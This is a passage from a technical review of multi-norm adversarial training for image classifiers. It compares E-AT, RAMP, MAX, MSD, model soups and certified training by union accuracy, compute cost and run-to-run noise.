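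Jiang and Singh's E-AT runs on the ResNet-18 also score lower than Croce and Hein's. With an L2 test radius of 0.25, E-AT trains exactly as it does at the usual radii, and L2 hardly affects union accuracy, so E-AT should reach about 42.4%. Jiang and Singh measured 40.5%. RAMP's lead in their experiments with other radii may therefore be too large.

### Other L1 and L∞ radii

Jiang and Singh varied one radius at a time and compared union accuracies on the ResNet-18. The L2 radius stayed at 0.5.

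| L1 radius | L∞ radius | Full training: E-AT | Full training: RAMP | Fine-tuning: E-AT | Fine-tuning: RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2/255 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| 12 | 4/255 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| 12 | 12/255 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 31.9 |
| 12 | 16/255 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 20.5 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 8/255 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| 9 | 8/255 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| 15 | 8/255 | 39.2 | 43.3 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
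| 18 | 8/255 | 38.0 | 41.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |

RAMP leads in every row, by 3.2 to 6.3 points in full training and 1.3 to 3.3 points in fine-tuning. Even if about two points of the lead in full training come from a weak E-AT baseline, RAMP still leads in all eight settings.

RAMP's lead is largest when L∞ attacks are much more damaging than L1 attacks. At an L∞ radius of 16/255, the fully trained RAMP network has 25.7% accuracy in L∞ and 32.6% in L1, compared with 18.8% and 47.7% for E-AT. The gain of seven points in L∞ and loss of 15 in L1 help union accuracy but hurt average accuracy. This tradeoff follows automatically from L_max, which trains on the more damaging attack for each image. At E-AT's final accuracies, its sampling rule would use L∞ attacks in only about 61% of batches.

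With an L∞ radius of 2/255, RAMP pairs L1 with L2, and its L∞ accuracy in full training is 73.3%, the same as E-AT's. E-AT still uses part of its compute on L∞ attacks, which add little here because the L2 ball contains the L∞ ball. In full training, MAX has a union accuracy of 56.4%, 2.7 points below RAMP's. In fine-tuning, the two methods are nearly equal, with 60.0% for MAX and 60.1% for RAMP. They are also nearly equal when fine-tuning at the larger L2 radius of 1.5. In both fine-tuning settings, RAMP's main benefit is that it needs one fewer attack per batch.

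### The strength and form of the penalty

Increasing λ lowers accuracy on unattacked images, both in fine-tuning, where Jiang and Singh tried values from 0.1 to 5, and in full training, where they tried 1.5 to 6. It has little effect on union accuracy. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 in fine-tuning changed union accuracy from 42.9% to 43.1% and lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 81.5% to 81.1%. They kept their usual values at most radii but changed λ in a few cases, for example to 1.5 when fine-tuning with an L1 radius of 6. E-AT has no comparable setting to tune.

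Jiang and Singh also replaced the KL divergence between the predictions with half the squared difference, and, in another run, with one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities. They fine-tuned the L∞-robust ResNet-18 with each of the three measures, using λ = 1.5.

| Penalty | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 80.9 | 45.5 | 47.3 | 43.1 |
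| Squared difference | 80.4 | 45.6 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Cosine | 81.6 | 45.4 | 47.0 | 42.9 |

The penalty with the highest union accuracy has the lowest accuracy on unattacked images, while the cosine penalty has the lowest union accuracy and the highest accuracy on unattacked images. Changing λ has a similar effect, so the three penalties may differ mainly in strength. For the cat in the earlier example, the KL divergence is 0.405, half the squared difference is 0.16 and the cosine penalty is 0.32, so the same λ weights them differently. Jiang and Singh acknowledge that each penalty may need a different λ. Choosing KL over the others does not seem important.

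### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The most direct successor adds a penalty to RAMP. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, proposed reducing the correlations between a network's weights during adversarial training. They start from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data:

$$\text{expected robust error} \;\le\; \text{robust error on the training set} + \Omega_{\text{adv}}$$

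The bound holds with high probability for L2 perturbations of a fixed size. Earlier versions assumed the weights were statistically independent. The version by Jin and colleagues allows correlations, and its Ω depends partly on how strong they are.

Estimating every correlation between weights would be impractical, so S2O uses the outputs of each layer's units instead. It computes the matrix A of correlations between these outputs and penalises the sum of its squared entries, ‖A‖²_F. For two uncorrelated units, the sum is 2, from the two ones on the diagonal. If their outputs have a correlation of 0.8, the sum rises to 2 + 2 × 0.64 = 3.28. The penalty changes neither the attacks nor RAMP's pairing loss, so it can be used alongside them.

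In tests on multiple norms, Jin and colleagues obtained the highest union accuracy by combining S2O with RAMP. They used two sets of radii, one with an L∞ radius of 2/255 and the other with an L2 radius of 1.5. These are the two settings where RAMP does not pair L1 with L∞, so the results do not show how much S2O adds to the usual pair. The bound does not explain a gain in union accuracy because it covers only L2 perturbations.

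*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) instead uses a mixture of experts, a model that sends each input to one or more specialised subnetworks. The experts come from points along a curve connecting trained networks in weight space. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy is 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD and 15.9% for ERMC, the other baseline. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reaches 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD and 37.5% for ERMC. It is also more accurate than both under each norm separately and on unattacked images. These comparisons do not show whether it outperforms RAMP.

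*Generalist++* (2025), a meta-learning method for reducing the trade-offs in adversarial training, includes RAMP and E-AT as baselines. But it defines union robustness as the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy under AutoAttack, which leaves out L1 and lets high accuracy on one norm offset low accuracy on the other. The fully trained ResNet-18s in the table above would score 55.9% with RAMP at λ = 5 and 55.1% with E-AT by that definition, shrinking RAMP's lead from 2.2 points to 0.8.

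## Adding norms in sequence, averaging fine-tuned weights, and certified training

E-AT and RAMP require choosing the norms and radii before training. If a new attack appears later, fine-tuning can make an already robust network robust to that attack too. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks can change the balance of robustness between norms without further training. Fine-tuning also works for networks whose robustness a verifier can prove, though so far only with small L1 radii.

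### Adding an attack to a robust network

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues call the first approach continual robust training in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks for 100 epochs. They then added StAdv, which shifts an image's pixels slightly, followed by L∞ and then ReColor, which changes the colours, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each. None of their sequences includes L1.

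The main version of the method draws one attack per batch from all those known so far, using E-AT's error-weighted rule. To limit the loss of earlier robustness, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$s_C(x) = \max_{\tilde x\,\in\, C(x)} \lVert h(\tilde x)-h(x)\rVert_2, \qquad R = \text{average of } s_C(x) \text{ over the batch}$$

Here h(x) is the list of logits for image x, C(x) contains the versions of x that the current attack C allows, and s_C(x) is the furthest that any of them moves the logits. This penalty compares an attacked version of an image with the original, whereas RAMP compares two attacked versions. A single attack step estimates the maximum, which limits the extra computation.

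The penalty comes from a bound on the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks, A and B. With high probability over a random sample of n images,

$$L_A-L_B \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_A(x_i)+s_B(x_i)\big)+D$$

where M limits how quickly the loss can change with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. The proof measures how far apart the two attacks can push the logits by going through the logits of the original image. If neither attack can move them far, the two losses must be close.

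The bound is loose. For the usual cross-entropy loss, M is √2, so if the two attacks move the logits by 1 and 1.5 on average, the bound allows their losses to differ by about 3.5. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. More importantly, the theorem compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a change in the network caused by fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation.

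The experiments are stronger evidence for the penalty. The table shows union accuracy over the attacks known at each stage, and the time for the last round of fine-tuning.

| Attacks used in fine-tuning | L2 | + StAdv | + L∞ | + ReColor | Hours, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 69.7 | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
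| One known attack per batch | 69.7 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| MAX over known attacks | 69.7 | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 8.5 |

Training on only the newest attack destroys most of the robustness to earlier attacks, and the penalty slows this loss but doesn't prevent it. When training continues to use the old attacks, the penalty adds 5.5 points to the final union accuracy. Part of that gain comes from the initial training. Before any training on StAdv, the L2 network had 48.2% accuracy under that attack with the penalty and 2.1% without it.

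The benefit depends heavily on the dataset and the order of the attacks. In a second sequence, Dai and colleagues started with L∞ and then added StAdv, ReColor and L2. The next table shows final union accuracy over the four attacks. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset, first attack | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, penalty | Random attack, from scratch | MAX, from scratch |
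|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 30.8 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 30.8 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 45.7 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 19.2 |

On all three datasets, switching to the sequence that starts with L∞ helps more than adding the penalty. On CIFAR-100, the penalty makes little difference in one sequence and lowers union accuracy by 2.5 points in the other. Adding L2 at the end is almost unnecessary on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, that round raised the network's accuracy against L2 attacks from 61.0% to 63.3% and its union accuracy over all four attacks by only 0.2 points.

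This approach avoids retraining from scratch when an attack is added. In the sequence that starts with L2, the last round with the penalty took 3.4 hours, while training a new network took 13.2 hours with a randomly drawn attack per batch and 61.1 hours with MAX. (The times for new networks count only the epochs up to the best checkpoint.) But the last round needs the network from the previous stage. Including the initial training, the whole sequence took 26.9 hours, about twice as long as training from scratch with random attacks. The appendix gives a shorter time for the initial training, which would reduce the total to 20.8 hours, still well above 13.2. If all the attacks are known at the start, adding them one by one takes longer than drawing them at random, but on CIFAR-10 it gives higher union accuracy.

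The defender must also be able to produce many adversarial images for each attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, address the case where only a few examples of each new attack are available. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, try to limit forgetting by giving the network several specialised subnetworks and routers that choose how to combine them.

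### Averaging the weights of fine-tuned networks

Sequential fine-tuning produces one network with one balance between the attacks. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, instead fine-tuned separate copies of a robust network, each against a single norm, and averaged their weights. Such an average is called a model soup. For an L∞-robust network with weights θ∞ and a copy fine-tuned against L1, with weights θ∞→1, the soup is

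$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to1}$$

If a weight is 0.8 in the first network and 0.4 in the second, it is 0.6 in the soup at w = 0.5 and 0.7 at w = 0.75. The soup is a single network of the usual size, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

Averaging weights differs from averaging predictions. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by b. With (a, b) = (1, 2) or (2, 1), it doubles every positive input, but with the average weights, (1.5, 1.5), it multiplies them by 2.25. If fine-tuning only moves the weights from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9), the original and fine-tuned networks multiply by 2 and 2.09. Averaging their weights gives 2.0475, close to the midpoint of 2.045. The size of this gap is a quarter of the product of the sizes of the two weight changes, so networks that have moved only slightly from a shared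 starting point are safer to average.

Networks trained separately can also store the same feature in different units, and averaging would then mix unrelated weights. Starting from the same weights keeps the units matched. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) traces the success of such averages to a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights have linear mode connectivity, meaning that networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well.

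Croce and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in one norm and fine-tuned copies for ten epochs in each of the other two. As w fell from 1 to 0 in the formula above, L∞ robustness declined gradually and L1 robustness rose. For pairs that included L2, some soups were more robust than the networks trained for those norms. L∞ robustness also improved slightly when the soup was 90% the original L∞ network and 10% the copy fine-tuned for L2.

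The soups do worst on L1 and L∞, the pair that matters most for union accuracy. With the same ten epochs of fine-tuning, MAX and SAT both gave better combinations of L1 and L∞ robustness than any soup. SAT with only these two norms is the same as E-AT with the norm drawn uniformly at random. Both SAT and the L1 fine-tuning needed for the soup run one attack per batch, so for a single fixed balance between the norms, the soup takes about as much compute as SAT and does worse.

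To cover all three norms, Croce and colleagues tried every mixture of the networks, varying each network's share in steps of 0.2. The best mixture had a union accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for MAX. It left out the L2 network, just as E-AT leaves L2 out of training.

Changing the mix in a soup requires no new training, whereas MAX and SAT need another fine-tuning run for every new balance. Each mixture still needs a robustness test. Testing one on 1,000 images with 40-step attacks in three norms takes up to 120,000 gradient computations, counting each image separately. An epoch of ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about 550,000. Testing all 21 mixtures in the grid could therefore take as much computation as four or five training epochs.

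Like short E-AT fine-tuning, the soups need a robust starting network. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues started from L∞-robust networks and obtained similar trade-offs after one epoch of fine-tuning per norm. They used an L2 radius of 4, which is twice the usual radius, so their union results are not comparable with those for E-AT or RAMP.

A soup can also work well on types of image changes that none of its networks trained on. Croce and colleagues mixed three robust networks with one fine-tuned on ordinary images, and tested the mixtures on eight image sets, including the original ImageNet and variants with sketches or corrupted photographs. They chose a separate mixture for each set using about 1,000 labelled images. Average accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 59.5% for the best single mixture used on all eight sets. In a further test, about 100 images were enough to choose a good mixture.

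### Certificates for several norms

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower bound because a verifier may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. A certified image is safe from every attack within the stated radii, including attacks not yet invented. MMR-Universal had already provided such certificates for small networks.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) applies the ideas behind MAX, random sampling and RAMP to certified training. Its framework, CURE, relies on interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input value and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. An image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest.

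These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a pixel value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit outputs x, and another outputs x − 0.1. Their outputs always differ by 0.1, but the separate ranges, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5, allow any difference from −0.1 to 0.3. To keep the ranges narrow during training, CURE runs an attack, then computes bounds only for a small box around the attacked image. The training loss therefore does not guarantee robustness, and a separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes the certificates afterwards.

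CURE trains on L2 and L∞. For each norm, it computes an upper bound on how far each wrong class's score can exceed the correct one's. It then turns these bounds into probabilities and uses the KL divergence to pull the two sets together. As in RAMP, the term covers only images that are already robust in one of the norms, here according to the interval bounds:

$$L = L_{\max} + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(d_\infty\,\|\,d_2)$$

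where L_max is the larger of the two certified losses, d∞ and d2 are the probabilities and η is usually 2. Suppose that the bounds for two wrong classes are −1 and −2 in L∞, but 0.5 and −2 in L2. The L∞ bounds are both negative, so the image is certified in that norm. The 0.5 prevents a certificate in L2. With a zero for the correct class, the probabilities are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) in L∞ and (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) in L2, and the KL divergence is 0.25. Reducing it pushes the 0.5 down towards −1.

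For full training, Jiang and colleagues also added RAMP's gradient projection. For fine-tuning, they started from a network that had already undergone certified L∞ training and used a fifth as many epochs. The table gives certified union accuracy for all three norms on a seven-layer convolutional network.

| Dataset | Radii (L1, L2, L∞) | L∞ only | MAX version | Random version | Fine-tuned | Full training |
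|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | 2, 1, 0.3 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 50.3 | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 3.5 | 16.8 | 24.0 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 14.8 | 22.6 | 27.0 | – | 30.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72/255, 36/255, 1/255 | 12.9 | 18.2 | 23.5 | 16.6 | 22.4 |

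(The abstract's figures of 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6% are gains over L∞ training in percentage points, not accuracies.)

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, multi-norm training adds almost nothing to L∞ training. At the larger radii it helps substantially, but it also substantially lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The fully trained network labels 49.5% of these images correctly and the fine-tuned one only 40.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, simple random sampling has the highest score, though Jiang and colleagues verified only 170 images, too few to separate it from full training.

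Aligning the bounds raised union accuracy at the larger CIFAR-10 radii from 16.8% to 23.6%, and adding gradient projection raised it to 26.3%. Most of the gain came from certifying more images in L2, where accuracy rose from 19.5% to 25.4%, while L∞ accuracy hardly changed. The theory behind alignment focuses instead on images that are robust in one norm but not in the other.

The L1 radii are much smaller than usual. On CIFAR-10 they are 0.5 and 1 instead of 12, although the larger of the two settings uses the usual L2 and L∞ radii. In every row of the table, the L1 radius is twice the L2 radius, so any L1 perturbation spread evenly over four or more values lies inside the L2 ball. This helps explain how CURE can leave L1 out of training. It could not use E-AT's geometric argument to leave out L2, because at the larger CIFAR-10 radii the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls contains an L2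 ball of radius only about 0.18.

MMR-Universal reached 35.4% certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CURE reached 61.2%, both at an L∞ radius of 2/255. But MMR-Universal's L1 radius was four times CURE's and its L2 radius was less than half of CURE's, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

Fine-tuning saves most of the epochs when a certified L∞ network already exists. At the measured speeds on one A40 graphics card, 36 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 take about four hours, while 180 epochs of full training take about 20. On MNIST, fine-tuning is faster even if the L∞ network has to be trained first. Both stages together take about 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for full training. The random version is the fastest way to train on both norms from scratch because it attacks half of each batch in L2 and the other half in L∞. It takes 101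 seconds per MNIST epoch, compared with 147 for the MAX version.

The robust networks in public collections are unlikely to be good starting points for certified fine-tuning. When Jiang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with ordinary PGD attacks in L2, the verifier certified only 10.2% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 56.6% after certified L2 training.

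## What each method keeps and what it costs

Croce and Hein trained five multi-norm methods on the same ResNet-18, so their CIFAR-10 results are the best starting point for comparing the methods. The table also includes Jiang and Singh's results for RAMP. The "Average" column is the mean accuracy over the three norms. Times are for 80 epochs on one V100 graphics card.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Average | Union | Seconds per epoch | Hours in total |
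|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 6.3 | 151 | 3.4 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 161 | 3.6 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 479 | 10.6 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 | 160 | 3.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 306 | 6.8 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 466 | 10.4 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 44.0 | about 330 | about 7.3 |
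| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 53.4 | 44.6 | about 330 | about 7.3 |

RAMP's times are estimates because Jiang and Singh timed it on a faster GPU, an A100. An epoch there took 157 seconds, compared with 78 for E-AT and 219 for MAX. Scaling by those ratios gives 320 to 335 seconds per epoch on a V100, slightly more than MSD.

### Full training

E-AT's union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than MAX's, but it trains in about a third of the time. MSD and RAMP take about twice as long to train as E-AT and roughly match MAX's union accuracy. AVG is a poor choice here, since SAT reaches the same union accuracy in a third of the time.

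The two methods that need the least computation have the highest average accuracy. MAX has 2.7 points more L∞ accuracy than E-AT but 4.4 points less L1 accuracy, so its extra computation mainly shifts robustness towards L∞, the weaker norm. MAX trains on the L∞ attack for at least three quarters of the images, while E-AT, at its final accuracies, would draw L∞ for only about 55% of its batches. Drawing L∞ more often might bring E-AT closer to MAX without extra computation, but neither paper tested this.

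Two differences in procedure complicate the comparison. Croce and Hein trained SAT and E-AT with APGD, but they trained AVG, MAX and MSD with older attacks that use fixed step sizes. These three slower methods might have done better with APGD. Croce and Hein also kept the most robust checkpoint of each ResNet-18 run, while Jiang and Singh kept the last one. Robustness often declines late in training, so this probably puts RAMP at a slight disadvantage. It may also help explain why Jiang and Singh's own E-AT runs on the ResNet-18 scored about two points below Croce and Hein's.

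On the larger WideResNet-28-10, MAX has the highest union accuracy at 47.4%, followed by MSD (46.9%), E-AT (46.4%), SAT (45.7%), AVG (45.1%) and MNG-AC (43.3%). MAX's lead over E-AT shrinks to one percentage point, but each MAX epoch still takes 2.7 times as long (2,479 seconds instead of 921).

The time E-AT saves could also go toward training a larger network. Thirty epochs of E-AT on the WideResNet took 7.7 hours and reached 46.4% accuracy, while 80 epochs of MAX on the ResNet-18 took 10.4 hours and reached 44.0%. However, the larger network needs several times as much computation to classify each image. The accuracy gain is also uncertain, because E-AT reached only 44.0% when Jiang and Singh ran it on the WideResNet.

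RAMP saves time over MAX by skipping the L2 attack, so the saving depends on how many steps that attack has. On CIFAR-10, each norm gets ten steps, so skipping L2 removes a third of the total. RAMP took 63% to 78% of MAX's time on the CIFAR-10 networks that Jiang and Singh timed. On ImageNet, L2 accounts for only five of MAX's 25 steps. An epoch on the ResNet-50 took 9.7 hours with RAMP and 11.6 with MAX, and an epoch on the transformer took 22.6 hours with RAMP and 28.2 with MAX. E-AT took less than half of RAMP's time on both networks.

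### Three epochs of fine-tuning

The methods differ less when they all start from the same L∞-robust ResNet-18. The table shows results after three epochs of fine-tuning, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation of the union accuracy.

| Fine-tuning | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Union | Minutes on a V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 47.4 | 41.0 ± 0.3 | 8 |
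| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 46.9 | 40.6 ± 0.4 | 24 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 42.2 ± 0.8 | 8 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 23 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 15 |
| RAMP, λ = 0.5 | 81.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 42.9 ± 0.2 | about 16 |
| RAMP, λ = 1.5 | 81.1 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 43.1 ± 0.2 | about 16 |

Jiang and Singh's version of this table misprints the starting network's union accuracy as 38.5%, which is its average accuracy over the three norms. The correct value is 7.7%. The error makes fine-tuning appear to add less than five points, when every method in the table adds at least 32.

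The choice of method changes the result by 2.5 points at most, and E-AT matches MAX in a third of the time. The slower methods have a larger advantage when the starting network is robust in L1. MAX and MSD both reach 41.5% union accuracy, compared with 40.3% for E-AT, 38.5% for AVG and 38.2% for SAT. From an L2-robust network, MAX reaches 40.0%, E-AT 39.4%, MSD 39.0%, SAT 37.2% and AVG 36.8%. These two starting networks are weak in L∞, so it makes sense that a method that trains mostly on L∞ attacks does well.

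### Comparing methods at equal compute

A RAMP epoch takes about as long as two E-AT epochs, so comparing the two methods after the same number of epochs favours RAMP. The next table instead pairs fine-tuning runs that take roughly the same time, all starting from the L∞-robust ResNet-18. The RAMP runs use λ = 0.5.

| E-AT epochs | E-AT: no attack | E-AT: union | RAMP epochs | RAMP: no attack | RAMP: union |
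|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 43.1 | 3 | 81.5 | 42.9 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 42.6 | 3 | 81.5 | 42.9 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 42.8 | 5 | 81.7 | 43.6 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 43.2 | 7 | 82.1 | 43.8 |

In the shortest runs, the two methods have about the same union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks. In longer runs, RAMP's union accuracy is 0.6 to 0.8 points higher, but its accuracy on unattacked images is 2.3 to 2.5 points lower. The better choice for longer runs depends on how often the network will be attacked.

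RAMP may be the better choice when more training time is available. It reached 44.6% union accuracy after ten epochs and 44.9% after 15, which take about as long as 20 and 30 epochs of E-AT. There are no E-AT runs of that length to compare, but E-AT's union accuracy barely changed between five and 15 epochs.

MAX and MSD do no better than E-AT at equal compute. Three epochs of MAX take as long as almost nine of E-AT and give 42.2% robust accuracy, while E-AT reaches 42.6% after seven epochs and 42.8% after ten. Three epochs of MSD take as long as about six of E-AT and give 42.6%, which is no higher than E-AT's results after five and seven epochs. MSD is also slightly less accurate on unattacked images.

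If no robust network exists yet, the total training time also includes the time to train one. The following table combines Jiang and Singh's A100 times with the accuracies above, assuming 80 epochs of L∞ training at 78 seconds each.

| Route to a multi-norm ResNet-18 | Hours on one A100 | No attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT from random weights, 80 epochs | 1.7 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| L∞ training, then 15 epochs of E-AT | 2.1 | 84.6 | 43.2 |
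| L∞ training, then 15 epochs of RAMP | 2.4 | 83.0 | 44.9 |
| RAMP from random weights, λ = 5 | 3.5 | 81.2 | 44.6 |
| MAX from random weights | 4.9 | 80.4 | 44.0 |

L∞ training followed by RAMP takes half as long as MAX and does better on both measures. It is also faster than RAMP from random weights and 1.8 points more accurate on unattacked images. It therefore looks like a good use of compute to train first on the hardest norm alone, with one attack per batch, and add the second norm only at the end. However, the evidence comes from one architecture on one dataset, and the E-AT result and probably the RAMP result come from single runs.

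### Which differences are larger than the noise

Results vary from one training run to the next. For full training, MAX and E-AT each have a standard deviation of 0.7 points over three runs, so the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.6. The actual difference is 1.6 points, nearly three times the standard error, and is probably real. RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over MAX, at λ = 5, is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.5. In three-epoch fine-tuning, RAMP leads E-AT by 0.7 to 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.4.

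The longer fine-tuning runs are harder to judge because a gap of 0.6 or 0.8 points between single runs is weak evidence by itself. The three-epoch E-AT run in that series scored 41.2%, a point below the five-run average. But RAMP leads at 5, 7, 10 and 15 epochs when the methods train for equally many epochs, so the pairing loss probably gives some advantage. The size of that advantage at equal compute is uncertain.

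The choice of test images adds another error. With 1,000 images, a union accuracy of 42% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times0.58}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

and with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images it would be 0.5 points. Repeating the training doesn't reduce this error if every run uses the same images. Croce and Hein give a count of 1,000 for their tests on large networks and on attacks outside the three norms, but no count for their comparisons on the ResNet-18. Jiang and Singh used the full test sets for their large networks.

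Much of the sampling error cancels when two methods are tested on the same images. If two networks have different outcomes on 10% of 1,000 images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about one percentage point. Much less of the error cancels between papers that used different sets of images, so a one-point gap between their scores is weak evidence that one method is better, even if the training and attacks were the same.

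### Published and re-run scores

Scores for the same method often differ more between papers than scores for different methods differ within one paper. In the table, "new run" means the later group trained the network again.

| Method and network | Earlier union accuracy | Later union accuracy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD, ResNet-18 | 47.0 | 41.4 | Stronger attacks on the same network |
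| MSD, ResNet-18 | 41.4 | 43.9 | New run |
| E-AT, WideResNet-28-10 | 46.4 | 44.0 | New run, full AutoAttack |
| E-AT, WideResNet-70-16 | 51.2 | 51.6 | New run, full AutoAttack, more images |
| E-AT, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 21.7 | 17.8 | New run, full AutoAttack, more images |
| E-AT, ImageNet XCiT-S | 26.7 | 23.4 | New run, full AutoAttack, more images |

MSD is the clearest example because the network did not change. Maini and colleagues had reported 47.0%, which would be the highest score in the ResNet-18 table at the start of this section. When Croce and Hein attacked the same network with APGD, it scored only 41.4%, so the original figure was too high. They then trained a new network with MSD and got 43.9%, so the method can also do better than the original training run did.

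The two drops for E-AT probably have different causes. On the WideResNet-28-10, accuracy in Jiang and Singh's run was lower by 2.4 points in L∞, 1.1 in L1 and 0.7 on unattacked images. AutoAttack's two APGD versions usually find nearly all the L∞ failures in adversarially trained networks, so the stronger evaluation is unlikely to explain most of the L∞ drop. Both groups also kept the final checkpoint of a 30-epoch run, so a likelier explanation is a difference in the training code, which Jiang and Singh had to rewrite.

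On ImageNet, lower learning rates may have contributed to the drop, along with the smaller batches and the stronger evaluation. Jiang and Singh's rates were half of Croce and Hein's for the ResNet-50 and a fifth for XCiT-S. With only one epoch of training, the networks may have gained less L1 robustness as a result, although smaller batches also mean more updates. Testing Croce and Hein's original networks with full AutoAttack would separate the effect of training from that of the evaluation.

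Such changes can reverse a ranking, as they do for RAMP and E-AT on the WideResNet-28-10. Reported figures can also differ within a single paper. Croce and Hein give MAX a union accuracy of 43.3% on the ResNet-18 in their text, but 44.0% in their table. They describe the 43.2% from 15 epochs of E-AT fine-tuning as similar to the 43.3% figure.

### Whether L1 scores are still too high

Better L1 attacks caused some of the largest past corrections to robustness scores, so the scores above might fall again. Two papers from 2026 suggest that any further drop on CIFAR-10 will be small.

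Scionis and colleagues attacked a multi-norm network from Maini and colleagues with ensembles that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. On 1,000 images at an L1 radius of 12, the network had 41.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 40.3% under the largest ensemble, a difference of ten images. AutoAttack used about 4,200 forward and backward passes per image, and the largest ensemble had a budget of 12,000. The extra computation does not explain the whole difference, because a 4,000-pass ensemble lowered accuracy to 40.7%.

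On the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had not used to design the ensembles, L1 accuracy was on average 0.6 points lower under the ensembles than under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The largest drop was 2.5 points. AutoAttack was slightly stronger on three of the 13, so combining the two evaluations would give somewhat lower scores than either alone.

A one-point drop in L1 should change union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a point. The network from Maini and colleagues had only 35.5% accuracy in L∞, so many of the images that fall to the better L1 attack probably already fell to an L∞ attack. (This L∞ accuracy is well below the 43.1% that Croce and Hein measured for the original MSD network, so the two groups probably tested different networks from the same paper.)

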